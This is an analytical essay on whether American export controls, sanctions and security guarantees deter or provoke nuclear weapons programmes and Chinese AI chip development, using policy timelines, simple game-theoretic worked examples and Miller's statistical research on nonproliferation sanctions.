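# Do American export controls, sanctions and security guarantees prevent or provoke nuclear and AI programmes?

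## The question, the policy tools and the terms

Since 1945 the United States has tried to limit which other states build nuclear weapons. Since 2018 it has also tightened its rules on the semiconductor chips that China can buy or make, partly to slow Chinese work on artificial intelligence (AI). In both fields, Washington withholds technology, threatens or imposes penalties, and offers protection or access to states that hold back. Critics object that such policies can backfire because a government that cannot buy a technology, or fears losing its supply, has a reason to make its own.

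The objection is common in the debate on chips. The Washington think tank CSIS judges, in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, that the controls imposed since 2022 have made limited progress towards their goals and have clearly accelerated China's existing drive for self-reliance. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told President Trump much the same while lobbying for permission to sell to China, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, though Nvidia stood to profit from those sales. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took the opposite view in testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation*, calling controls on chips and chipmaking tools one of the most powerful instruments the United States has in its technological competition with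 China. On nuclear weapons, *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) credits American policy with helping to keep their spread slow, but argues that the policy is becoming less effective.

Nuclear proliferation means the spread of nuclear weapons, or of programmes to build them, to more states. AI proliferation means the spread of the ability to build advanced AI to more states. AI models and the chips they run on need to be counted separately, because a country can be strong in models and weak in chips. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a competitive language model, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that the company used an American chip, Nvidia's H800, for the model.

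### Four outcomes and a counterfactual

The words "prevent" and "provoke" cover four different outcomes.

| Outcome | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Does the government authorise work towards a weapon? | Does it pay for domestic chips or models that it could otherwise import? |
| Speed | How many years does each stage take? | How far do its chips and models lag behind the leaders? |
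| Success | Does it end up with a working weapon? | Can it make good chips in quantity, and competitive models? |
| Dependence | Does it still need American fuel, arms or protection? | Does it still need American chips, tools or software? |

One policy can both provoke a programme and delay it. Suppose the United States bans the sale of an advanced chip. The buyer's government may fund a domestic substitute that it would otherwise have ignored. If the ban also covers the tools for making chips, the project may take ten years instead of five and produce a chip that is worse than the American one but needs no American licence. Observers will call the ban a provocation if they look only at the new subsidy, and a success if they look only at the delay.

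American officials have mostly described the aim of their chip policy as restricting or delaying China's progress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules, said those of 2022 and 2023 restrict China's ability both to purchase advanced computing chips and to manufacture those "critical for military advantage". The rules of December 2024 aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Judged by those aims, a bigger Chinese subsidy is a drawback of the policy, but the policy fails only if China's chips and AI arrive as soon as they would have without it, or sooner. Nuclear policy usually has the stricter aim of ensuring that the state never builds the weapon.

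Judging any of these policies therefore requires a counterfactual, an account of what the state would have done without the policy. Comparing before and after is a poor substitute, because other things change at the same time and because the United States tends to act against states that already look determined. In 2014 China adopted a national plan to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. The broad export controls came in 2022, so they cannot have caused China to start, but they may have caused it to spend more or to favour domestic suppliers that its firms had previously avoided.

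The outcomes can diverge even before a policy begins. In the years when China first pursued self-sufficiency in earnest, its purchases of American chipmaking equipment grew. The Congressional Research Service puts American exports of this equipment to China at $1.4 billion in 2014 and $6.8 billion in 2021. Direct sales then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024. The controls probably account for some of that fall, but the figures leave out American equipment sold through third countries and don't distinguish Chinese factories that were refused a tool from those that chose a domestic supplier.

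Claims that American policy stopped nuclear programmes face the same difficulty. Anderson and colleagues name West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan as states that the United States coerced or persuaded out of their nuclear programmes. American policy deserves the credit only if at least some of those governments would otherwise have continued, and would not have been stopped by cost or opposition at home.

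### The tools

Withholding technology is the oldest of the tools. Soon after the Second World War, the United States moved to cut off nuclear cooperation it had promised Britain, its partner in building the first atomic bombs. The modern form is the export control, a rule that forbids selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Many listed items are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military applications.

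American export controls can apply to a product, a customer or a method of manufacture. BIS lists controlled products on the Commerce Control List and sets out, for each destination, whether a seller needs a licence and how officials will judge the application. A "presumption of denial" comes close to a ban, whereas "case-by-case" review leaves room for approval. For customers, BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them with controlled American goods. The foreign direct product rule covers methods of manufacture. Under this rule, if a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American technology, software or equipment, it may need an American licence to ship the chip to a restricted Chinese customer, even though the chip never enters the United States. Without the rule, a Chinese company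 could have its chips made abroad with the tools that American firms may not send it.

Sanctions are economic or political penalties that a government threatens or imposes to change another state's conduct. They overlap with export controls, since a refusal to sell can itself be a punishment. But an export control can slow a programme without changing the government's mind, because its engineers lack the part, whereas a sanction has to change the government's decision. It also matters whether the United States threatens a sanction or imposes it, because a successful threat may leave no programme for a historian to find, while a sanction in force is evidence that any earlier threat was not enough.

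A security guarantee is a promise by a stronger state to defend a weaker one, sometimes with nuclear weapons. It addresses the motive for building a bomb, because a state that trusts its protector has less need of one. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States agreed to closer consultation with South Korea on nuclear matters, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment not to build nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues read the exchange as a sign that Washington now has to "pay more" for the same restraint. The nearest counterpart in chip policy is a promise of reliable supply.

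Finally, the United States can grant access in return for restraint. In the nuclear field, it has offered reactors and fuel to states that accept limits on their use. Its bargaining power depends on the conditions other sellers set. In talks with Vietnam in 2014, the United States wanted a binding promise not to enrich uranium but had to settle for a non-binding statement of intent, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. For chips, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into groups with different degrees of access. Some people also favour selling chips to China, a rival, to keep Chinese firms reliant on American suppliers.

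All four tools depend on an assurance, a credible promise that a state will not be penalised or lose its supply if it complies. A government that expects punishment whatever it does gains nothing by complying. Anderson and colleagues argue that agreement between the American parties therefore matters to nuclear policy, because a state will hesitate to give up a weapons programme for good in return for a deal that the next president may abandon.

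The tools can also work against each other. An alliance that reassures an ally may frighten its neighbour into wanting a bomb. Civil nuclear cooperation gives the supplier some influence over the programme, but it also builds skills that a weapons programme can use.

### Nuclear basics

A nuclear weapon needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and for most states this material is harder to obtain than a workable bomb design. The first of two routes to it is enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The same machines can produce both, so a civilian enrichment plant worries other governments.

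The second route is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature but forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common isotope of uranium, absorbs neutrons. A state then has to dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. A power reactor without a reprocessing plant therefore gives a state spent fuel and experience but no usable bomb material. This is why controls on nuclear exports concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing.

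Nuclear latency means having the technology to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. Several states have been in this position for decades. Latency complicates any count of policy successes, because a policy may stop a state from building a bomb and still leave it able to build one fairly quickly.

Scholars who compile data on nuclear programmes commonly divide them into three stages. A state is exploring when its leaders authorise a study of the weapons option, or when research begins under bodies that would run a weapons project. It is pursuing when its leaders decide to build weapons, or when it works on technology that has no other plausible use. It has acquired nuclear weapons when it first tests a device or holds a working one. Assigning a stage takes judgement because governments hide such decisions, and datasets disagree about when some programmes began. The stages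 still help show where a policy has an effect, since a sanction that discourages exploration may do nothing to a state already pursuing weapons.

The main legal barrier is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire the weapons, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, a body linked to the United Nations. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A member may leave on three months' notice. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and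 North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The treaty left exporting states to settle much of the detail of nuclear trade. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on lists of sensitive equipment and on conditions for selling it. Since 1992 they have generally required a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status to place all its nuclear activities under inspection. Each government applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export law.

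### AI basics

Modern AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers using vast amounts of data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both steps use computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised processors such as Nvidia's graphics processing units, which carry out many calculations at once. Because some of these chips are much more powerful than others, analysts often measure their combined computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

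A processor of this kind also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked in layers and placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts regard this memory as a key obstacle to China's production of advanced chips. A factory needs chipmaking tools to make either component. The best known are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light, and an older generation uses deep ultraviolet.

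Governments can control chips, chipmaking tools and memory at the border because these are physical goods that are hard to copy, and few companies make the best of them. Those companies are in the United States or in countries that work closely with it. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* highlights the Netherlands and Japan, which have joined the United States since 2022 in restricting exports of chipmaking tools to China. Smuggling happens, as Huang acknowledged to a Senate committee in December 2026, but smugglers have to move hardware, and a lithography machine can be the size of a bus.

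Compute is harder to control at a border because a customer in one country can rent chips in another, which lawyers call remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that a company that only provides computing capacity is not exporting anything. BIS did not restrict such services for Chinese companies until November 2026.

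Models are harder still to control, because a model's weights are a computer file. If a developer publishes the weights, as with open-weight models, anyone can download a copy and no later export rule can recall it. A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse customers, and in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful private models, but the government never enforced this requirement and has since removed it (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

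### American chip controls, 2019 to 2026

Most of the steps up to September 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's timeline. The later steps come from its *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

- May 2019: the Commerce Department puts Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip-design company, on the Entity List.
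- May 2020: BIS extends its rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology.
- December 2020: BIS lists SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.
- October 2022: BIS restricts advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the tools for making such chips, for China as a whole.
- October 2023: BIS widens the limits to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below them.
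- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and lists 140 further organisations.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system.
- April 2025: the government halts sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules.
- May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July and August 2025: the government lets H20 sales resume, then sets a charge of 15 per cent of the proceeds.
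- September 2025: BIS extends its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspends the change in November.
- January 2026: BIS moves Nvidia's more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access, requires licences for chips going to several more countries, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The affiliates rule remains suspended until 10 January 2027 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

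This sequence makes it hard to treat "the export controls" as one event with one date. The government has loosened controls as well as tightened them, and listing a company has rarely cut it off completely. BIS reportedly licensed over $100 billion of exports for Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, when both companies were on the Entity List or being added to it. Chinese buyers have also had time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service notes that slow drafting of new rules can alert firms early enough to stockpile chips and tools, and that Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 oblige Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. A Chinese laboratory that did well in the year after a new rule may have been using hardware bought before it took effect.

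## How a restriction could cause or prevent a rival programme

When a foreign supplier stops selling a product, or looks likely to stop, a government has to decide whether making it at home is worth the cost. A restriction makes a home-made product more valuable, because it no longer competes with the import, but may also make it slower, more expensive or impossible to produce. Which effect is stronger depends on the product and the state, so theory can show when a restriction would provoke or prevent a programme, but not how often those conditions hold.

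### How a restriction can provoke

Losing access to imports makes domestic research more valuable. A factory gains little from developing a slightly worse version of a component it can buy abroad, but once the component is unavailable, even a mediocre substitute keeps the factory running. The factory can also redesign its products to do without the component, or move into other products. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found signs of such adaptation after the United States restricted exports of certain dual-use goods to China in 2007. Chinese firms that had imported the goods applied for more patents, both in the restricted technologies and in others.

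A ban also gives domestic producers a protected market. A new chipmaker usually struggles because its customers can buy something better from abroad. After a ban, those customers have to buy what the local firm can make, and their orders help pay for the next version. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods also patented more after 2007, but almost entirely in those goods.

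*A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) formalises a related effect, in which less productive firms enter the market after a government bans sales at a choke point in the supply chain. In the model, the ban benefits foreign firms and harms those of the country that imposed it, unless almost all existing and new producers cooperate. This effect depends on new firms being able to enter the market, which they may not be if the same government controls the tools they need.

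A restriction on one product can also signal hostility and make buyers expect further cut-offs. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the US government added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022. It then added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of these companies had helped Russia get round export controls, but CSIS argues that the additions also signalled distrust of broad parts of Chinese industry. Companies that are not on the list may reasonably prepare to be added.

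American suppliers can strengthen that expectation by being more cautious than the law requires. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that export controls led to a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains. Suppliers that lost a Chinese customer because of the controls became less likely to take on new Chinese customers, probably because they feared that those customers would pass the goods on.

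Customers in allied countries also have a reason to keep an alternative if a restriction interrupts their access, even temporarily. In 2026 the US government required a licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (*Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). It exempted certain trusted partners on 26 June, and international access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July.

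A buyer facing a restriction usually has quicker options than building at home. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues expect buyers without access to AI chips to turn first to smuggling, to chips that fall outside the controls, and to rented computing power. Over a longer period, they argue, the restriction strengthens the incentive to build a supply chain free of American technology, though this would be extremely difficult. A control with gaps therefore denies less than a tight one, but it can also provoke less, because a buyer who can still smuggle chips or rent computing power has less need of a home industry.

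### How a restriction can prevent

A state that cannot buy a tool has to develop it before it can make the product. This raises the cost and delays the product, and foreign firms may have a better one by the time it is finished. It also lowers the chance of success, because every additional step has to work. If a chip requires four technologies and a state has an 80 per cent chance of mastering each one it tries to develop, its chance of success is 64 per cent when it can buy two of them and 41 per cent when it has to develop all four.

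*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both are physical and take great resources and intricate processes to make. The paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used for a model and the model's score on standard benchmarks, and concludes that controls on chips substantially limit what "rogue actors" can do. The correlation does not show how far a developer with fewer chips could compensate with better methods. The conclusion is also easier to accept for a terrorist group, which has no prospect of building a chip industry, than for a large state.

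Prevention usually requires the cooperation of other suppliers. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that CoCom suffered from mistrust and violations even under highly favourable conditions. American attempts to enforce the rules on allied firms caused political crises within the alliances. The article also points out that Huawei recovered from the controls meant to cripple it, partly by developing its own technology and diversifying its products.

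A government may never authorise a programme if it expects to be penalised for it. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, is among those who argue that the threat of American sanctions has deterred some nuclear programmes in this way.

### A worked example

Suppose imported chips are worth 10 a year to a state, or 100 over ten years. A home programme would cost 30 and take four years to produce a chip. If the supplier cut off imports at the start, home chips would replace them for the remaining six years and be worth 60. If imports continued, home chips would add nothing.

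Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance of a cut-off. Its expected gain from building is

60*p* − 30

which is positive only if *p* is above 50 per cent. A state that puts the chance at 20 per cent does not build.

Now suppose the United States bans the chip. The cut-off is then certain, so the programme gains 60 − 30 = 30 and the state builds the chip itself. If the United States also bans the chipmaking tools, the programme might take eight years instead of four. The home chip would then replace only two years of imports, worth 20, so the programme would lose 10 and the state would not build, although it has lost the same imports.

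A penalty for building is subtracted from the state's gain. After a ban on the chip alone, a penalty of 20 does not stop the state from building, because it would still be 10 better off, but a penalty of 40 does.

A government may also value independence for reasons other than sales, such as supplying its armed forces in a war or resisting political pressure. The economist Olivier Kooi modelled the security value of making goods at home in a confrontation with China over Taiwan, and found that semiconductors were among the most valuable industries to bring back. If the state in the example values independence at 20, it builds even when both the chip and the tools are banned. At that value, it also builds while imports are still flowing if the chance of a cut-off exceeds about 17 per cent. At any value above 30, it builds even if its imports are perfectly secure, so a promise of supply would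 not stop it.

| Situation | Value of the home chip | Other gains or penalties | Cost | Net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports open, 20% chance of a cut-off | 12 | 0 | 30 | −18 | Does not build |
| Chip banned | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Builds |
| Chip banned, penalty of 40 | 60 | −40 | 30 | −10 | Does not build |
| Chip and tools banned | 20 | 0 | 30 | −10 | Does not build |
| Chip and tools banned, independence worth 20 | 20 | +20 | 30 | 10 | Builds |
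| Chip and tools banned, twenty-year horizon | 120 | 0 | 30 | 90 | Builds |

The last row extends the period to twenty years. The programme still takes eight years but then replaces twelve years of imports. A delay that deters a government planning for ten years may therefore not deter one planning for twenty. China's 2014 national chip plan covered sixteen years.

To prevent the programme over ten years, the ban on tools must also keep the home chip's development time above seven years. If another country sells enough tools to shorten that time to six years, the home chip is worth 40 and the state builds it. The United States has then provoked a programme and slowed it by two years.

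### Why a threat needs an assurance

In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller sets out three conditions for the threat of sanctions to deter a nuclear weapons programme. The target must believe the threat, the penalty must outweigh the benefit of the weapon, and the target must believe it will avoid the penalty if it does not pursue the weapon. Governments often neglect this last condition, called assurance.

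In the example, a penalty of 40 stops the state from building after a ban on the chip. But suppose the state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States will impose the penalty even if the state does not build. It then expects a penalty of 20 without building, so building adds only another 20. The state gains 10 by building and goes ahead. If it is certain to suffer the penalty either way, the threat does not deter it, however large the penalty is.

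The same applies to an offer of renewed access. Suppose that after banning the chip, the United States offers to resume sales if the state gives up its programme. The programme would cost 30 to build and be worth 60 once built, a net gain of 30, while the imports are worth 100 if the promise holds. Before building, the state should accept if it thinks the promise has more than a 30 per cent chance of holding. After building, it can't recover the 30 it spent and would give up something worth 60, so it should accept only if it puts the chance above 60 per cent. An assurance therefore has to be more credible after a programme exists than before.

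The CNAS commentary argues that American conduct has weakened this credibility. Severe sanctions on Iraq continued after it dismantled its programmes for weapons of mass destruction following the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States overthrew its government in 2003. Libya agreed to give up its programmes in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, but in 2011 the United States backed the NATO air campaign that overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The commentary makes similar criticisms of American policy towards North Korea and Iran. These cases are good evidence that compliance did not bring lasting safety, but weaker evidence that this led any other government to build weapons. Miller recommends delivering sanctions relief promptly, and consulting Congress more closely so that a later administration is less likely to undo a deal.

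In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield writes that the chip controls then in force cut off all of China's access to advanced chips. He proposes an agreement under which China could regain some access if inspectors could verify its assurances. Such an offer would give China something to lose, but it would also supply the computing power that the controls exist to deny. Washington has to offer some renewed access if it wants to change China's decisions, but it has little to offer if it wants China to have fewer chips whatever China decides.

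Frequent policy changes neither deny a rival the technology nor assure it of future supply. In 2025 the United States halted H20 chip sales to China and then allowed them again. Chinese buyers could once more obtain the chip, but they had new evidence that the supply might stop.

### Models of economic coercion

In the example, the state builds because it fears losing its imports, but it may also build because it fears what it would have to give up to keep them. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a dominant country, the hegemon, that threatens to withdraw something other countries depend on. Their main application is financial services, which they assume become more productive as more firms use them.

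The model has three stages. Each government first sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms, and it cannot change them later. The hegemon then makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which they must meet its demands or lose access to its services. Production follows. If *V* is a firm's profit with access and *V*° its profit without, the firm will accept any demand *T* that leaves it no worse off:

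*V* − *T* ≥ *V*°

The hegemon therefore demands the whole difference, *V* − *V*°, leaving the firm with only *V*°. The firm's government can make it better off only by improving the home alternative. That alternative works better when more local firms use it, so every firm that uses the hegemon's service weakens it. In the basic model, the government's best policy is therefore to subsidise the home service and block the foreign one completely. All countries end up worse off than they would be without the coercion and the defences against it.

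This result depends mainly on the assumption that the hegemon takes all the gains from trade and makes no binding promise to take less. Clayton and colleagues describe complete separation as an extreme outcome but expect a tendency towards it in their more general model.

In the worked example, a promise by the United States to limit its demands could help both sides. A state with no home programme loses 100 if the United States cuts it off, so Washington can demand concessions worth up to 100 and leave it with nothing. If the state first spends 30 on a programme worth 60, Washington can demand only 40, and the state keeps 60, or 30 after subtracting what it spent. The state therefore builds the programme, even though the United States never stops selling. If Washington can credibly promise never to demand more than 50, the state keeps 50 instead of 30 by not building, and Washington receives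 50 instead of 40. Clayton and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model, where a hegemon that limits its own coercion attracts more countries into its network and keeps more of its power.

They also find that power falls quickly as alternatives appear. A country that controls 85 per cent of an input has much less power than one that controls 95 per cent, because the extra 10 per cent available elsewhere can be enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand the pressure. A modest home industry may therefore make a country considerably more independent, even if it never matches the foreign one.

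The model is more useful for understanding how restrictions provoke a programme than how they prevent one, because every country in it can produce the home service from its own resources and the hegemon cannot ban the tools for making it. The model's hegemon also wants concessions, whereas the American chip controls are meant to hold China back. Still, the model explains why a state might start a programme years before anyone restricts its imports.

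Becko and O'Connor (2024) study the problem from the stronger country's side. In their dynamic model, as Liu and colleagues describe it, governments choose trade and industrial policies in peacetime to gain leverage in a later conflict, which gives a great power a reason to keep a rival dependent. The argument assumes that peacetime trade patterns change slowly, because a rival that could switch suppliers overnight would give up no leverage by importing. Liu and colleagues add that governments using such strategies should allow for the possibility that export controls make the target more innovative and so reduce the leverage.

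*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) summarises a game-theoretic model of export controls by Jiho Yoon and colleagues (2026). In the model, controls that are too strict can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while controls that are too lax allow persistent evasion. Its most effective controls combine calibrated enforcement with compliance costs that exporting firms can manage.

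Strictness backfires in this way only if losing access increases the rival's effort by more than it reduces the rival's ability to succeed. In the worked example, adding a US ban on tools has the opposite effect and stops the programme. The effect of a stricter policy therefore depends on what it bans, since banning more finished chips mostly raises the reward for making them at home, while banning more tools mostly makes that harder.

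### A model of nuclear programmes

These economic models leave out the danger of an attack, which is central to *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016). The book argues that a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity.

Debs and Monteiro conclude that a state wants the bomb only if it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally to protect it. Their book quotes a Brazilian navy minister who said that building a bomb "would be stupid" because Brazil had no threats. A state that wants the bomb also needs conventional forces or an ally's protection to deter an enemy from attacking before the bomb is ready, so weak and unprotected states cannot get it.

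A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers that are not theirs, shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose the bomb is worth 100 to a threatened state, the programme costs 30, and an attack would destroy the programme and do another 80 of damage. If *q* is the chance of an attack, the expected gain from trying is

100(1 − *q*) − 80*q* − 30

A weak state without an ally might face a 60 per cent chance of attack if it tries to build a bomb. Its expected gain from building one is −38, so it does not try, despite having a strong motive. If an ally's protection reduces the chance of attack to 20 per cent, the expected gain rises to 34 and the state goes ahead. But if the state trusts the ally to keep protecting it, the bomb may be worth only 20 to it, and building would then be a loss even with no risk of attack. The ally might also threaten to withdraw its protection as soon as it discovers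 the programme. If the state believes the threat, the chance of attack returns to 60 per cent and the state does not build.

A partly reliable guarantee can therefore be the kind most likely to lead a state to build a bomb. Debs and Monteiro argue that a weak state is likely to acquire the bomb only if it has a powerful ally that will not promise reliable protection in future and cannot credibly threaten to abandon it immediately. The argument assumes that a programme takes time and that an enemy can attack before it is finished. Without that danger, a weak state with no ally would have the strongest motive to build a bomb and little to stop it except cost and technical difficulty.

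## Statistical evidence on nuclear sanctions

American sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme that was already running. Miller, in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), counts three successes in 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all carried on. Miller nevertheless concludes that the policy worked, because the threat of penalties kept other states from starting a programme. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) had already argued that, since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt ongoing programmes but have deterred states that depend on the United States from starting one.

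*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) contains four scholars' reviews of Miller's book and a reply from Miller. Three reviewers accept that the threat of sanctions limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but question how large its effect was. The fourth, the historian Jayita Sarkar, is more sceptical.

### Why a successful threat can look like a failure

Suppose ten states are inclined to build a bomb. Eight depend on the United States for trade, aid or protection. They expect to lose these if they start a programme, so they never start. The other two have little to lose, so they start, and they carry on after the United States sanctions them. A study that counts only imposed sanctions would find that sanctions failed both times, and would miss the eight states that the threat of sanctions stopped.

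This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the cases we observe differ systematically from those we do not. The table compares the example with three other situations.

| Situation | Inclined to build | Start | Give up under sanctions | Success rate of imposed sanctions | Deterred by the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat deters the eight dependent states | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 8 |
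| Threat deters nobody | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Only two states want a bomb | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Three dependent states expect no penalty, start, then give up | 10 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 5 |

The success rate is zero in each of the first three rows, so we can't use it to judge whether the threat works. The number of programmes differs between the first and second rows, but not between the first and third, because a state that fears sanctions and a state that never wanted a bomb both have no programme.

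In the last row, sanctions succeed more often because the threat of them was less convincing. Miller explains the American successes against South Korea and Taiwan this way, since both began their programmes before Congress had made penalties likely, and both gave way under pressure. A government can also underestimate how much sanctions will hurt, for instance by expecting only American penalties when many countries join in. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, takes this to be the book's explanation of why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down.

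The same selection effect appears in research on sanctions in general. Nooruddin (2002) modelled jointly whether governments impose sanctions and whether those sanctions succeed, and found that the unmeasured factors that make sanctions more likely also make success less likely. Imposed sanctions are therefore a poor sample for judging whether threats work, though this doesn't show that any particular threat deterred anyone.

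### What Miller compared

Miller looked for a change in which countries started programmes, to find the states that the threat of sanctions deterred. His statistical analysis covers a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and examines whether each one pursued nuclear weapons, which does not include only exploring the option. He measures a country's dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and the American troops stationed there. The article also includes case studies of South Korea and Taiwan and an original dataset of American sanctions against nuclear programmes.

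The analysis divides the period at 1976, when Congress began to write the penalties into law. The Symington Amendment of that year prohibited most American assistance to any country trafficking in enrichment equipment or technology outside international safeguards (Hathaway 2000, *Confrontation and Retreat*). The Glenn Amendment of 1977 added a further ban on foreign assistance. Before these laws, a government that relied on American aid could hope that a sympathetic president would overlook its nuclear programme. Afterwards, the president needed a waiver to continue the aid.

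If the threat deterred states, dependence should have made more difference after 1976 than before. A simplified model of this comparison is

log-odds of pursuit = *a* + *bD* + *cL* + *d*(*D* × *L*) + other factors

where *D* is a country's dependence on the United States, and *L* is 0 up to 1976 and 1 afterwards. The term *b* captures how dependence was related to pursuit before the laws, and *b* + *d* captures the relationship afterwards. Anything that made all countries less interested in the bomb after 1976 would lower *c*. Miller's theory predicts that *d* is negative, meaning that the odds of pursuit fell further for dependent countries.

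Suppose that 10 out of 100 dependent countries and 10 out of 100 independent ones started nuclear programmes before the laws. If interest in the bomb then halved everywhere, each group would start 5 new programmes. If the threat of sanctions caused the decline instead, the dependent group might start only 1, while the independent group might still start 10.

Miller found, as he had predicted, that after 1976 countries that depended more on the United States were significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from when he joined the faculty, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980. Only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards, and neither depended much on the United States. The rate fell from about one new programme every two years to two in more than three decades. Miller says in the roundtable that no country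 firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s.

These counts describe the whole decline, but the threat of sanctions may account for only part of it. Miller's claims vary in strength. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, attributes the decline largely to American policy, especially the threat of sanctions. The 2014 article says sanctions contributed to it. The book claims only that dependence and a credible threat make pursuit less likely, other things being equal.

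Fuhrmann goes further and infers from the book that without American policy the world would have far more than nine nuclear powers. The statistics don't establish this, because they concern starting a programme rather than completing one. Libya, for example, began a programme in the 1970s and never obtained a weapon. Deterring ten programmes might therefore prevent far fewer than ten new nuclear powers.

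### Few programmes and several possible causes

The overall decline is unlikely to be due to chance. If "nearly a dozen" means eleven, thirteen new programmes began between 1960 and 2014. If they had been spread randomly over those years, the probability of two or fewer starting after 1980 would be below one in a thousand. The true probability is somewhat higher, because one country's programme can prompt another's, but still low.

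The evidence for the link to dependence is weaker. If half of all countries depended little on the United States, there would be a one-in-four chance of both late starters coming from that half by chance alone. Iran and Iraq were also at war from 1980 to 1988, which gave each a strong motive that most countries lacked. The argument therefore relies heavily on the contrast with earlier decades, when dependent states such as South Korea and Taiwan started programmes. With so few cases, moving one or two start dates to the other side of 1976 could change the estimate noticeably.

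The most obvious rival explanation is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which took effect in 1970, only six years before the American laws. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's post-1976 variable may partly reflect the treaty's effect. Adding a second variable for the years after 1970 would not do much to separate the two effects, since the variables would overlap almost completely.

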